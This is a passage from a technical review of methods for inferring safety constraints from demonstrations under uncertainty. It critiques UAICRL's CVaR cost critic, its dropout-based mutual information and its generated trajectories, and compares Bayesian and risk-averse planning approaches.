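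But this measure uses one probability per path, so it can't show whether the width is right. The training objective can't either, because it depends only on the quantile. At 90% confidence, Beta(2.8, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both have a quantile of about 0.44, although the first represents less than two pieces of evidence and the second represents 98. A thousand near-identical crossings of the same floor can also still count as a thousand pieces of evidence, even though they may provide little more evidence than a single crossing.

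BICRL avoids the objection because it computes the likelihood of each candidate set and uses Bayes' rule to determine the width of the posterior. It can still use the wrong value for β or the wrong assumption about how slippery the floor is, and it works only when there are few enough states to list.

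## The second view: a separate component for each kind of uncertainty

Most methods in the previous section train the policy on average cost once they have inferred a constraint. Even if the inferred constraint is exactly right, the agent can still move close enough to a forbidden cell to slide into it. Xu and Liu argue that uncertainty causes different problems at the two steps of the ICRL loop, and that each step needs its own remedy. In the policy step, random transitions can carry an agent across a correctly inferred boundary. In the constraint step, the network has to assign costs to trajectories unlike any in its data, because a policy in training explores places that no demonstrator visited.

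They also argue that people tend to avoid risk, so an agent that considers only average cost cannot reproduce what people do. This is plausible for human drivers, but it doesn't describe the simulated robots in their experiments. In the official code, which Jasonxu1225 published as *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the demonstrators are trained with the true constraint using PPO-Lagrange, a standard algorithm that limits average cost.

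According to Xu and Liu, no earlier method could handle both kinds of uncertainty. In a table in their conference slides, they list VICRL as handling only the epistemic kind, and in the paper they describe the causal-entropy methods as sensitive to the aleatoric kind. Their claim that no earlier method handled both seems too strong for BICRL, which computes a posterior over constraints from a causal-entropy likelihood and so can represent both, at least on small grids. A later survey by Liu and colleagues, including Xu, lists BICRL and VICRL as methods for stochastic environments with partial data. But neither method makes the policy itself sensitive to risk, which is the first thing UAICRL changes.

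### Limiting the worst outcomes

UAICRL replaces the limit on average cost with a limit on CVaR:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

The full objective also includes a bonus for the policy's causal entropy. The constraint network infers the costs c, because the agent never observes the true costs.

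Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often applies a risk measure to everything the agent optimises. Xu and Liu object that this can make an agent so conservative that it collects little reward, so they apply CVaR only to the costs. This lets them evaluate a self-driving car's travel time by the average and its violations by the worst cases.

The choice of α matters a great deal here. Xu and Liu use 0.25 for two of their five simulated robots and 0.95 for the other three. Under their definition, α = 0.95 averages the worst 95% of outcomes, which is almost the mean. For a 10% chance of a cost of 1, CVaR is 0.4 at α = 0.25 and 0.105 at α = 0.95, while the mean is 0.1. Some authors define α the other way round, so 0.95 means the worst 5%. But Xu and Liu use 0.25 as the risk-averse setting in a separate comparison, which fits their printed definition. If they kept to that definition, three of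 the five robots trained with almost no risk aversion.

### The cost critic

UAICRL's distributional cost critic represents the future cost from each state by 64 quantiles, with a smooth curve fitted through them. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the future cost stays below nine times in ten. During training, an observed cost above the current estimate of this quantile raises the estimate nine times as much as a cost below it lowers it, and the estimate settles where the increases and decreases balance.

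The critic doesn't have to wait for the end of each walk. It uses the distributional Bellman equation,

$$Z(s) \overset{D}{=} C(s,A) + \gamma Z(S'),$$

where Z(s) is the random total of discounted future costs from state s, and S′ is the next state. The sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. After each step, the critic takes its predicted distribution for the new state, shrinks it by γ, shifts it by the cost just incurred, and uses the result as a training target for the old state.

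Suppose the agent stands on a wet cell W. Its next step slides into Y one time in ten, at a cost of 1, and nothing else on the route has a cost. With 64 evenly spaced quantiles, the top six are 1 and the rest are 0. The worst quarter is 16 quantiles, so the estimated CVaR is 6/16 = 0.375, close to the exact value of 0.4. If the slide happened only once in two hundred steps, all 64 quantiles would be 0 and so would the estimate, although the exact CVaR would be 0.02. The fitted curve may reduce such errors, but rare accidents are hard to capture for any critic with a limited number of quantiles.

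Xu and Liu found, surprisingly, that more noise did not always worsen performance, and they give a similar explanation. They suggest that the critic detects small amounts of noise poorly, so the constraint responds less to risk, while more noise visibly widens the predicted distribution and the agent acts more cautiously.

### From the critic to the policy

UAICRL trains its policy with a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. PPO estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. UAICRL estimates one advantage for reward, Aʳ, and another for cost, Aᶜ, and favours actions with a high value of

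$$A^r_t - \lambda\,(A^c_t - \epsilon).$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the price of cost in units of reward.

The printed algorithm updates the multiplier λ using the difference between the average cost of the recorded steps and the budget ε. (As printed, the update lowers λ when the cost is too high. This is presumably a sign error, since λ should rise in that case.) The update does not use CVaR, although the constraint is meant to limit CVaR. With the sign corrected, λ would fall on the earlier route because the mean cost of 3 is below the budget of 4, even though the route's CVaR of 10 violates the limit.

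The mismatch has less effect in Xu and Liu's experiments because they set ε to 10⁻⁸. CVaR at α = 0.25 is never more than four times the mean, so a policy that kept one within such a small limit would almost keep the other within it too. In practice, the inferred costs are never exactly zero, and λ would keep rising under either rule. The difference would matter if the budget were large enough to allow occasional violations.

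Risk therefore enters the policy update only through the cost advantages. These are sums of one-step surprises:

$$\delta_t = c_t + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s_{t+1})] - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s_t)], \qquad A^c_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma g)^k \delta_{t+k}.$$

The number g, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises count. Xu and Liu set it to 0.9 or 0.95 for costs.

For example, with γ = 1 and α = 0.25, a step onto the wet cell W at first looks 0.4 worse than a step onto a dry cell with no future cost, because W's CVaR is 0.4. When the agent moves on from W, the actual cost averages only 0.1, so the next surprise averages −0.3. The sum adds g times this surprise to the step onto W, which then looks worse by an average of 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.13 with g = 0.9, or 0.115 with g = 0.95. An ordinary critic that predicts the mean would give 0.1.

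Most of the extra caution therefore disappears when the outcome, accident or not, comes soon after the risky choice. If the outcome came twenty steps after the step onto W, the figures would be 0.36 and 0.29, much closer to the full CVaR. If it is decided in the same step as the risky choice, there is no extra caution at all, because the printed algorithm averages over what actually happened. Some of the caution evidently survives, though, since Xu and Liu report fewer violations with CVaR than with the mean in most of their tests with a known constraint.

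### Mutual information from dropout

The second component handles trajectories outside the training data. For such a trajectory τ̄, UAICRL estimates the mutual information term from the first section, applied to whether the trajectory is allowed.

The estimate requires several models, and UAICRL gets them from a single network by dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. Each pattern of missing units gives a slightly different model ω_m with its own prediction. For M such samples, the estimate is

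$$I \approx H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p(\Phi \mid \bar\tau;\omega_m)\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big[p(\Phi \mid \bar\tau;\omega_m)\big],$$

where Φ is the answer, "allowed" or "not allowed".

The method comes from a study of image classifiers, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018). Smith and Gal blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. The first produced realistic but ambiguous digits, for which total entropy rose while mutual information stayed roughly constant. The second simply mixed the pixels, producing images unlike any real digit, and mutual information had a clear peak. Mutual information thus separated unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, as UAICRL requires.

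Smith and Gal also tried to detect images of cats and dogs altered to fool the classifier. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, mutual information scored between 0.53 and 0.73 across all the attacks. Total entropy from the same dropout network scored below 0.5 in almost every case, probably because many unaltered photographs were ambiguous. Mutual information did better, but even a score of 0.73 is far from reliable.

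More worryingly, Smith and Gal found that a dropout network was confident about nonsensical images in some regions far from the training data. They explain that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, while quite different solutions may fit the data equally well. A small ensemble of separately trained dropout networks removed some of the false confidence. UAICRL uses a single network, so its dropout samples may agree about a region simply because they share most of their weights.

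### What the objective rewards

UAICRL subtracts the mutual information from the usual ICRL objective:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Big( \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \phi_{\omega_m}(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat D}\big[\log \phi_{\omega_m}(\hat\tau)\big] \Big) - \kappa\, I .$$

D contains the demonstrations, D̂ contains the nominal trajectories, and κ is the weight of the new term. Training penalizes high mutual information.

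A small value can have several causes, though. Suppose two dropout samples each estimate the feasibility of an unfamiliar path. The table shows the entropies in nats.

| Feasibility in the two samples | Total entropy | Average entropy within samples | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

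In the first row the samples disagree strongly. If training moves both to 0.5, the mutual information falls from 0.368 to zero, although nobody has learned anything about the path. Total entropy stays the same, but the calculation now attributes all of it to chance. Training could also move both samples to 0.1 or both to 0.9, and the mutual information would again be zero, whether or not the path was allowed.

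An equivalent formula that Wimmer and colleagues give for a finite set of models shows why. Mutual information is the average divergence of the models' predictions from their mean, so it is zero whenever the models agree. Mutual information is a reasonable measure of ignorance if only new evidence can remove disagreement, but here the training procedure can remove it directly.

UAICRL's final objective makes this worse. Xu and Liu drop the first of the two entropies, on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the network parameters ω. In exact Bayesian inference that is correct, since the averaged prediction takes in every possible ω and so depends on no particular one. In Smith and Gal's estimate, however, the average comes from the dropout samples, and it changes as training changes the weights those samples share. After the deletion, the new term in the objective is

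$$+\,\kappa\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big[p(\Phi \mid \bar\tau;\omega_m)\big],$$

which rewards each sample for being unsure.

Before the weight κ is applied, this reward is 0.325 both for samples that disagree at 0.1 and 0.9 and for samples that agree at 0.1. It is highest when both samples are at 0.5. The full mutual information would at least stop pushing the samples once they agreed at 0.1, but the remaining term still pushes them towards 0.5.

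Where there are demonstrations, the data keep the network from representing all its epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. Suppose a one-step path counts once as a demonstration and once in the entropy term, which has weight κ. The demonstration pushes the path's feasibility towards 1, and the entropy term pushes it towards 0.5. They balance at about 0.78 with κ = 1 and at more than 0.999 with κ = 0.1, so a small weight is nearly harmless where there are data. Xu and Liu's list of main hyperparameters doesn't include κ, so it's hard to say how strong the entropy term's effect was in their experiments.

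The value of κ hardly matters away from the data, because any positive weight eventually moves the prediction to 0.5 if nothing else affects it. The trajectories in this term are by definition unlike the training data, so only the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs can keep the prediction from moving there.

What a feasibility of 0.5 means depends on the length of the path. A path's feasibility is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, so if a long unexplored path of a hundred equally doubtful steps has a feasibility of 0.5, each step has a feasibility of 0.993. Taken literally, the objective would then give each of those steps a cost of only 0.007, but would give a one-step path a cost of 0.5, and neither number is based on anything the demonstrators did.

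### Generating trajectories

UAICRL addresses the missing data by generating more. Xu and Liu argue that the entropy they dropped reaches zero if the dataset already contains a trajectory and its feasibility. They therefore add labelled artificial trajectories to both halves of the dataset. These give the likelihood terms data in unfamiliar regions, where the terms can counteract the push towards 0.5.

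The generator is a flow network, a model that assigns an amount of "flow" to each action, like water running from the start of the task to its end. The flow into each intermediate state must equal the flow out. If 4 units enter a cell and 3 leave by one action and 1 by another, the generator picks the first action with probability 0.75. Choosing actions in proportion to their flow produces a variety of trajectories, whereas an ordinary policy would concentrate on the best one.

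With continuous actions, the flow can't be summed over every possible action. UAICRL uses an approximation from *CFlowNets* by Li, Luo and colleagues (2023), which samples a limited number of actions in each state. They prove that the error falls rapidly as the number of samples grows. Xu and Liu use 50 samples to balance the flows. Because the inflow to a state depends on its possible predecessors, a second network predicts which state an action must have come from.

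Xu and Liu train two flow networks. The expert flow gets a reward of 1 at the final state of each recorded demonstration and 0 everywhere else. The nominal flow gets the same kind of reward at the final states of the policy's own trajectories. To generate a trajectory, the method starts at an initial state, samples an action according to its flow, executes it, and repeats this until the task ends. It labels every trajectory from the expert flow "allowed" and every trajectory from the nominal flow "not allowed". It never checks a generated trajectory against the constraint, which is unknown.

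In ordinary ICRL, positive labels apply only to things that demonstrators really did. UAICRL extends them to trajectories that nobody demonstrated.

The grid with the avoided cell shows how this could go wrong. The demonstrators take the detour and the first policy walks straight through X, but both end at the goal, so the two reward functions are identical. The two flows can differ only because they train on different paths. No demonstration enters X, so the expert flow has to balance only at the cells along the detour, and the flow it assigns to a step into X depends on how the network generalises. If that flow isn't close to zero, the expert generator will sometimes go through X and label the path "allowed". The nominal generator will probably produce the same path with the opposite label, and the outcome then depends on which generator produces it more often.

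Final states are more informative in some other tasks. In one robot environment, a two-legged robot must not go past a certain point behind it, although moving backward is easier, so a trajectory's final position is a good indication of whether the robot obeyed the rule.

### Do generated trajectories add evidence?

Suppose the generator has access only to the data D and a source of random numbers. Once D is known, its output G carries no further information about which constraint C holds, so by Bayes' rule

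$$p(C \mid D, G) = p(C \mid D).$$

A learner that treats generated trajectories as new demonstrations will change its beliefs even though nobody has observed anything new. In the earlier example with β = 1, five detours multiplied the odds that X is forbidden by about 710, which raised the learner's belief from 1% to 88%. If a generator adds five more detours and the learner counts them as independent, the factor becomes about 500,000 and the belief rises to 99.98%.

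The printed algorithm is a partial exception because it executes the generated actions to find the next state, so it can gather real information about the environment's dynamics. That may help if the dynamics are unknown, but it provides no information about what is forbidden.

The generator adds the assumption that trajectories resembling the demonstrations are also allowed. Xu and Liu say that generated trajectories resemble the training data in a latent space, the network's internal summary of its inputs, even when their states and actions look different. Liu and colleagues add in their survey that the generator recombines parts of recorded trajectories, and that the enlarged dataset describes the feasible and infeasible trajectories more accurately.

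That can be a good assumption. If drivers travel at 30 and 32 metres per second without breaking a rule, 31 is very likely to be fine too, and a network that has overfitted the recordings may need that example in its training. Xu and Liu show a grid on which an earlier method had learned unnecessary prohibitions, and UAICRL avoided them with the help of generated paths. But similarity is least reliable at the edge of what is allowed, where an agent most needs to know the constraint. Xu and Liu's highway task has a speed limit of 40 metres per second. A generated trajectory at 40.1 resembles a demonstration at 39.9 about as closely as one at 39.7 does, and if an expert flow produced it, it would be labelled "allowed".

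Training moves both dropout samples towards 1 if the label is "allowed" and towards 0 if it is "not allowed". The mutual information approaches zero in either case, so a low value after training doesn't show that the label was right. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* instead gets the missing information from new demonstrations, which requires someone available and willing to give them.

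### Reasons and limitations

Xu and Liu's main defence of the generator is that it helped most where they expected epistemic uncertainty to be greatest. An observation consists of 18 or 113 numbers for three of the robots, and 10 or 4 for the other two. A dataset of fixed size covers a smaller share of the larger spaces, and the generated trajectories helped more there. This supports their view that the generator fills gaps in the data, but it doesn't show that the generated trajectories contain new evidence, because a sensible assumption about similarity would have the same effect.

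Xu and Liu acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theory. Work on inferring rewards has made progress by describing the whole set of rewards that could explain the demonstrations. They consider the equivalent set of constraints difficult to define, because constraints may be hard, soft or probabilistic, and different algorithms enforce them differently. They also tested few alternatives to CVaR, although other risk measures would fit the same framework. For environments with unpredictable noise, they suggest adding robust optimisation, which prepares a policy for the worst of several possible models.

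Another limitation of the design is that UAICRL never passes its estimate of epistemic uncertainty to the policy. The constraint step is meant to reduce the disagreement between models, but the policy step receives only a single inferred cost for each action. The agent is therefore no more careful when the dropout samples still give 0.1 and 0.9 than when they both give 0.5.

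## The third view: one measure of risk for both

The third view makes the policy sensitive to both kinds of uncertainty by merging them. The agent estimates the probability of each outcome, accounting for both chance and its own ignorance, and acts cautiously based on that single distribution. The reasoning is that a violation does the same harm whether it happened by chance or because the agent didn't know the rule.

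### A decision that can't wait

Suppose an agent on the slippery floor has to step now. It gives a 20% probability to X being the forbidden cell and 80% to Y, and a step into X slides into Y one time in ten. The probability of a violation is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. In general, the predictive probability of an outcome z after an action a is an average over the candidate constraints C, given the demonstrations D:

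$$p(z \mid a, D) = \sum_C p(C \mid D)\; p(z \mid a, C).$$

For this one step, the distribution of cost is the same as if the agent knew the rule and had a 26% chance of slipping into a forbidden cell. Expected cost and CVaR at every level depend only on that distribution, so they are also the same. If the cost of the detour is a fifth of the cost of a violation, an agent that minimises expected cost should take the detour in both cases.

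Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede the point for forced decisions and note that Bayesians often use it to defend a purely probabilistic approach. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) go further and derive the measure of uncertainty from the decision, defining it as the expected loss of the best available action. For a numerical prediction with squared error, this is the variance. In the example, the measure is 0.2, the loss from taking the detour, however the uncertainty is split between chance and ignorance.

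The argument works only if the distribution includes the agent's ignorance. In an experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a car can take a short route through a hazard that it has observed only a few times. An agent that applied CVaR to a best estimate of the crash probability was unsafe until it had enough observations. Suppose the car has made three passages without a crash. The observed crash rate is zero, so the CVaR computed from it is also zero, however cautious the agent is. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would put the probability of a crash on the next passage at 20%.

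### Beliefs inside the model

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. They use a Bayes-adaptive decision process, whose state includes the history h of everything the agent has observed. The history determines the agent's current belief about the transition function T, and the probability of the next state averages over that belief:

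$$T^+(s' \mid s,h,a) = \int T(s' \mid s,a)\; p(T \mid h)\, dT .$$

The agent then maximises the CVaR of its total reward, so the worst outcomes are now the lowest totals. CVaR counts a low total whether it comes from an unfavourable environment or from bad luck in a favourable one.

Rigter and colleagues prove this by describing CVaR as the expected result against an adversary. The adversary can make bad environments, and bad transitions within them, more probable, but the product of the factors by which it does so along any path can't exceed 1/α. Suppose a bridge is icy with probability 10%, a car on an icy bridge crashes half the time, and a crash counts as a loss of 1. At α = 0.1, the product can be at most 10. The adversary can use the full factor of 10 to make ice certain, which raises the crash probability from 5% to 50%. Or it can multiply the probability of ice by 5 and the probability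 of a crash on ice by 2, which gives the same crash probability and the same CVaR of 0.5.

In one experiment by Rigter and colleagues, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet on six rounds of a game. It doesn't know its chance of winning, but its prior has a mean of about 91%. One planner replaced the prior with this mean. When it tried to maximise the worst 3% of outcomes, it had nothing left in those cases. The planner with the full belief hardly bet and kept 9.98. The researchers explain that the averaged model underestimates the chance of repeated losses. With a fixed 91% chance of winning, the probability of losing all six rounds is about 1 in 1.8 million, but under the prior it is about 1.9%.

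In a second experiment, a car crosses a network of four types of road with unknown travel times. It earns 80 for arriving, minus the time taken.

| What the planner maximises | Mean of worst 3% | Mean of worst 20% | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 3% | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Worst 20% | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

Caution worked as intended, but it lowered average performance. These results also depend on a good prior, because Rigter and colleagues drew the environment for each of the 2,000 test episodes from the agent's own prior.

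### Caution at every step

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, apply the same principle to an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. The agent's learned model may wrongly predict high rewards for actions that nobody recorded. Earlier risk-averse methods used one technique to keep the agent near its data and another to handle chance. The new algorithm, 1R2R, uses risk aversion for both. It trains several models of the environment, draws possible next states from them at each simulated step, and trains the policy on the worst of these. An action looks bad if the models disagree about it, or if they agree that its outcome varies widely.

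For normally distributed outcomes the combination has a simple form. Let σ_A be the standard deviation due to chance, σ_E the standard deviation of the models' means, and K the rate at which value changes with the next state. At α = 0.1, CVaR lies below the mean value by

$$1.755\,|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the reduction is 8.8, and swapping the two standard deviations doesn't change it. Separate penalties of the same strength would add up to 12.3, so the joint measure is less conservative when both kinds of uncertainty are present.

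In a currency-trading task, 1R2R scored 64.0 in the worst 10% of runs, against 31.4 without risk aversion, while its mean fell from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with a single model, which can't represent disagreement between models, still scored 61.3 in the worst runs, so nearly all the benefit came from caution about chance. On robot tasks without any randomness, the benefit came from caution about missing knowledge, and training became unstable on some datasets if the researchers removed either the risk aversion or the extra models. The same mechanism can thus guard against both chance and missing knowledge, although the evidence for each comes from different tasks.

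1R2R did poorly on noisy robot tasks with recordings of mixed quality. On one walking robot it scored 10.8 in the worst 10% of runs, while a method with no risk measure scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues also concede that treating both kinds of uncertainty equally may be a mistake if the agent estimates one of them badly. They suggest risk measures with a separate setting for each kind, which would bring back part of the second view.

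### From unknown dynamics to unknown constraints

Neither study by Rigter and colleagues infers a constraint. In both, the uncertainty is about how the environment will respond, and the reward is either given or learned from recorded rewards. An agent with only demonstrations has no record of the penalty for violating a constraint.

The mathematics should carry over fairly directly. With a posterior over constraints in place of the belief about dynamics, the total cost G of a run under a policy π has the distribution

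$$P(G \mid \pi, D) = \sum_C p(C \mid D)\; P(G \mid \pi, C),$$

and the agent can limit the CVaR of G. The adversary argument needs only a random draw from a prior followed by chance, and it shouldn't matter whether the draw determines a transition function or a rule.

Learning during the run is harder to apply to constraints. An agent learns about the dynamics by seeing where each step takes it, but it can cross a forbidden cell without observing anything that reveals the violation. Its belief about the constraint then stays the same, so it has nothing to adapt to.

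*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) covers a case where the robot can sense the constraint. The method finds all the constraints, within a chosen family, under which the demonstrations are locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would have improved them. It keeps the prior over these constraints and gives the rest a probability of zero. Often no path satisfies every possible constraint, so the robot plans one that is safe with a chosen probability, updates its belief from what it senses on the way, and plans again. In tests on a robot arm and a quadrotor, the method was safer and more efficient than the alternatives. But the modeled systems are deterministic, so the belief covers missing knowledge but not slips.

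### A hundred trips

The main objection to a single measure is that chance and ignorance have different worst cases when an action is repeated, as in the earlier example of ten attempts. Suppose an agent makes 100 trips on a route with a 5% chance of a violation per trip, without finding out whether it has broken the rule. The 5% could be the chance of an accident that happens independently on each trip. Or it could be the probability that the route is always forbidden, so that either all 100 trips are violations or none are.

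| | Independent accidents | Always or never forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 99.4% | 5% |
| Worst 5% of cases, one trip | 1 | 1 |
| The same figure added up over 100 trips | 100 | 100 |
| Worst 5% of cases, all trips together | about 10 | 100 |

Someone who wants to avoid even one violation should prefer the second column, while someone who fears many violations should prefer the first. An agent given only the figure "5% per trip" can't tell the two situations apart.

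Defenders of the third view can reply that the agent should measure its risk over all the trips together. The last row of the table shows this measure, which separates the two cases without labelling either as aleatoric or epistemic. The agent needs a joint prediction for the hundred trips, which it can't get by copying the prediction for one trip a hundred times.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, illustrate the general point with a coin. One agent thinks each toss has a 1/3 chance of tails. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a 1/3 probability that it is always tails. They agree about the next toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1/3. Wen and colleagues prove that accurate joint predictions are enough for a good decision. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's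 joint prediction has an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence d from the ideal Bayesian one, its choice loses at most √(2d) in expected reward. For a divergence of 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1.

To simulate this correctly, a planner has to draw one candidate constraint and keep it for the whole run. Drawing a new one on every trip turns the second column into the first. The length of the run and the number of agents also matter. A hundred robots that share a constraint model and make one trip each face the same joint risk as one robot that makes a hundred trips, but calculating each robot's risk separately would miss that joint risk. Good joint predictions are also harder to get than good single ones. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compared neural-network methods on single predictions and on ten at a time, and found clear differences between them only in the second test.

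1R2R fails the hundred-trip test because it averages over its models and applies CVaR separately at each step. It would treat every trip as the worst case and give 100 violations in both columns. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) also applies CVaR recursively, for agents that can't fully observe their situation, and the same calculation again gives 100 in both columns.

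Another way of measuring risk step by step can even rank the two situations in the wrong order. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) computes CVaR for each immediate cost and then takes the ordinary expectation over the future. Suppose the agent now sees after each trip whether it has broken the rule, but continues either way. With independent accidents, every trip counts as 1 at α = 0.05, for a total of 100. If the route is always or never forbidden, the first trip counts as 1. The agent then knows whether the route is forbidden, so the other 99 trips count as 0.05 each on average, and the total is about 6. Yet the worst 5% of cases contain about 10 violations when accidents are independent and 100 when the route is always or never forbidden. According to the paper, its measure may underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated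 over time.

Rigter and colleagues still measured risk step by step in 1R2R, because this discourages the policy from leaving the region covered by the data at any point, and because errors in a learned model accumulate over long simulations. With CVaR of the total, an agent's judgment of which action is less risky can also change partway through a run. But Rigter and colleagues found step-by-step risk so hard to interpret that they evaluated 1R2R by the worst 10% of whole runs.

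### The value of asking

The other objection is that the agent can act to reduce its ignorance. Suppose the route saves a minute per trip and a violation is as bad as losing 30 minutes. At a 5% risk of violation per trip, the average trip loses half a minute, so an agent that looks only one trip ahead avoids the route whether the risk comes from independent accidents or from not knowing if the route is forbidden. With independent accidents, that is the right choice for all 100 trips. But if the route is either always or never forbidden, the agent can ask someone who knows the rule. It then has a 95% chance of saving 100 minutes, for an average saving of 95 minutes minus the time the question takes. If violations are visible, the agent could instead try the route once and stop if it turns out to be forbidden, for an average saving of 93.55 minutes. It can't do that if it must never break the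 rule.

A Bayes-adaptive planner can account for the value of asking questions without a separate reward for curiosity, provided questions are among its actions. Its state includes its beliefs, so it can plan for what it would do after getting an answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues connect this with their own measure, noting that if the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the expected reduction in its uncertainty equals the expected value of information in decision theory.

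But strong risk aversion can cancel this value. At α = 0.05, the worst cases in the example are exactly those in which the route is forbidden. Asking takes time and saves none there, so the planner won't ask even if an answer takes one second. At α = 0.1, the route is allowed in half of the worst cases, and asking is worth 50 minutes minus the time it takes.

Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, ten steps have about 62 billion histories. In the betting game, a nearly exact method took Rigter and colleagues 8,620 seconds, and it scaled too poorly to try on the car task. Their approximate tree search took 18 to 79 seconds per episode in the betting game. On the car task it took 205 to 256 seconds, compared with 74 for a planner that ignored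 risk. The search also has to compute the agent's belief at every branch, which rules out complicated priors. This much computation would be a serious obstacle to inferring constraints, since BICRL has to compute a new set of values for every candidate.

The planner also has a theoretical problem. It splits the CVaR of the total into smaller problems, one for each state and remaining adversary budget. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this split can give the wrong policy, however finely one divides the budget, and lists the 2021 method among those affected. In the calculation, the agent chooses its best action for each way the adversary might spend its budget, but a real agent has to commit to a policy first. The split does work for evaluating a fixed policy, so the account of CVaR as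 covering both kinds of uncertainty still holds. The measured results also hold, because they came from running the policies. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) adds an example in which no single policy is optimal at every starting level of risk.

Other risk measures are easier to optimise. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) combines both kinds of uncertainty under entropic risk, which weights bad outcomes exponentially, and computes the optimal policy efficiently. But some versions of its objective reduce to planning with the average transition probabilities. In the hundred-trip example, such a planner would treat a route that may be permanently forbidden as if each trip carried an independent risk of an accident.

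## The fourth view: a division into two kinds is not enough

The first three views disagree about what an agent should do with epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but they all assume that somebody can tell the two apart. Critics of the division doubt this, arguing that whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model, and that two categories are too few for everything researchers have classified under them.

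### Where the model stops

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. They write about risk in engineering, where "aleatory" is the usual word for aleatoric.

On the slippery floor, a step goes sideways one time in ten. Suppose this is because a quarter of the tiles are wet, and people slide on wet tiles 40% of the time and never on dry ones. A model that ignores wetness treats the slides as pure chance, with a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the agent can check whether a tile is wet, the same variance splits into 0.03 that the check removes and an average of 0.06 that remains. A model that also tracked the exact placement of each foot might remove most of the rest, so the aleatoric part can shrink twice without any change to the floor.

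*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the border between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a decision about where to stop refining the model, not a property of the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for dice, which are predictable given enough microscopic detail, but argues that the view has clear limits in fundamental physics, where the theory includes chance. Demonstrators' slips and carelessness are presumably more like dice, in that a detailed enough model could predict them.

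Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still find the labels useful, because readers can see from them which uncertainties the modeller could reduce. They add that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and that a modeller who mislabels it may miss this dependence. For example, if one unknown rule governs all hundred trips in the previous section, either all of them are violations or none are.

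### A rule that isn't among the candidates

Suppose the real rule on the floor is that nobody may enter X while carrying a load. All the recorded demonstrators have empty hands, so they walk through X. The learner's candidate constraints are sets of forbidden cells, and after a hundred such walks every candidate that includes X has been ruled out or is very improbable. The remaining candidates all allow entry to X, so the mutual information term is close to zero. A robot carrying a load will then treat X as almost certainly allowed and break the rule by entering it.

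*The frame problem in quantitative practice* calls this a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. A posterior can't represent it, because averaging over models covers only the models included in the average.

Some researchers do fit uncertainty from a wrong model class into the two categories, but they disagree about which one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, since someone could choose a better model class, but concede that it is very hard to capture, let alone quantify. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a rival school that counts it as aleatoric, because infinite data would not remove it while the model class stays the same. Calling it aleatoric seems dangerous when inferring constraints, because that would treat a missing rule as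 chance and so suggest that there is nothing more to find out.

### More quantities than names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the confusion comes from using two names for many different quantities. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations recorded in a dry week, when 2% of steps slip, but will work on a wet floor, where 10% slip. Its simulator fixes the risk at 5%, however much data arrives. The entropy of whether a step slips is then 0.14 bits in the training data, 0.47 bits on the wet floor and 0.29 bits in the simulator. Researchers have called all three aleatoric uncertainty.

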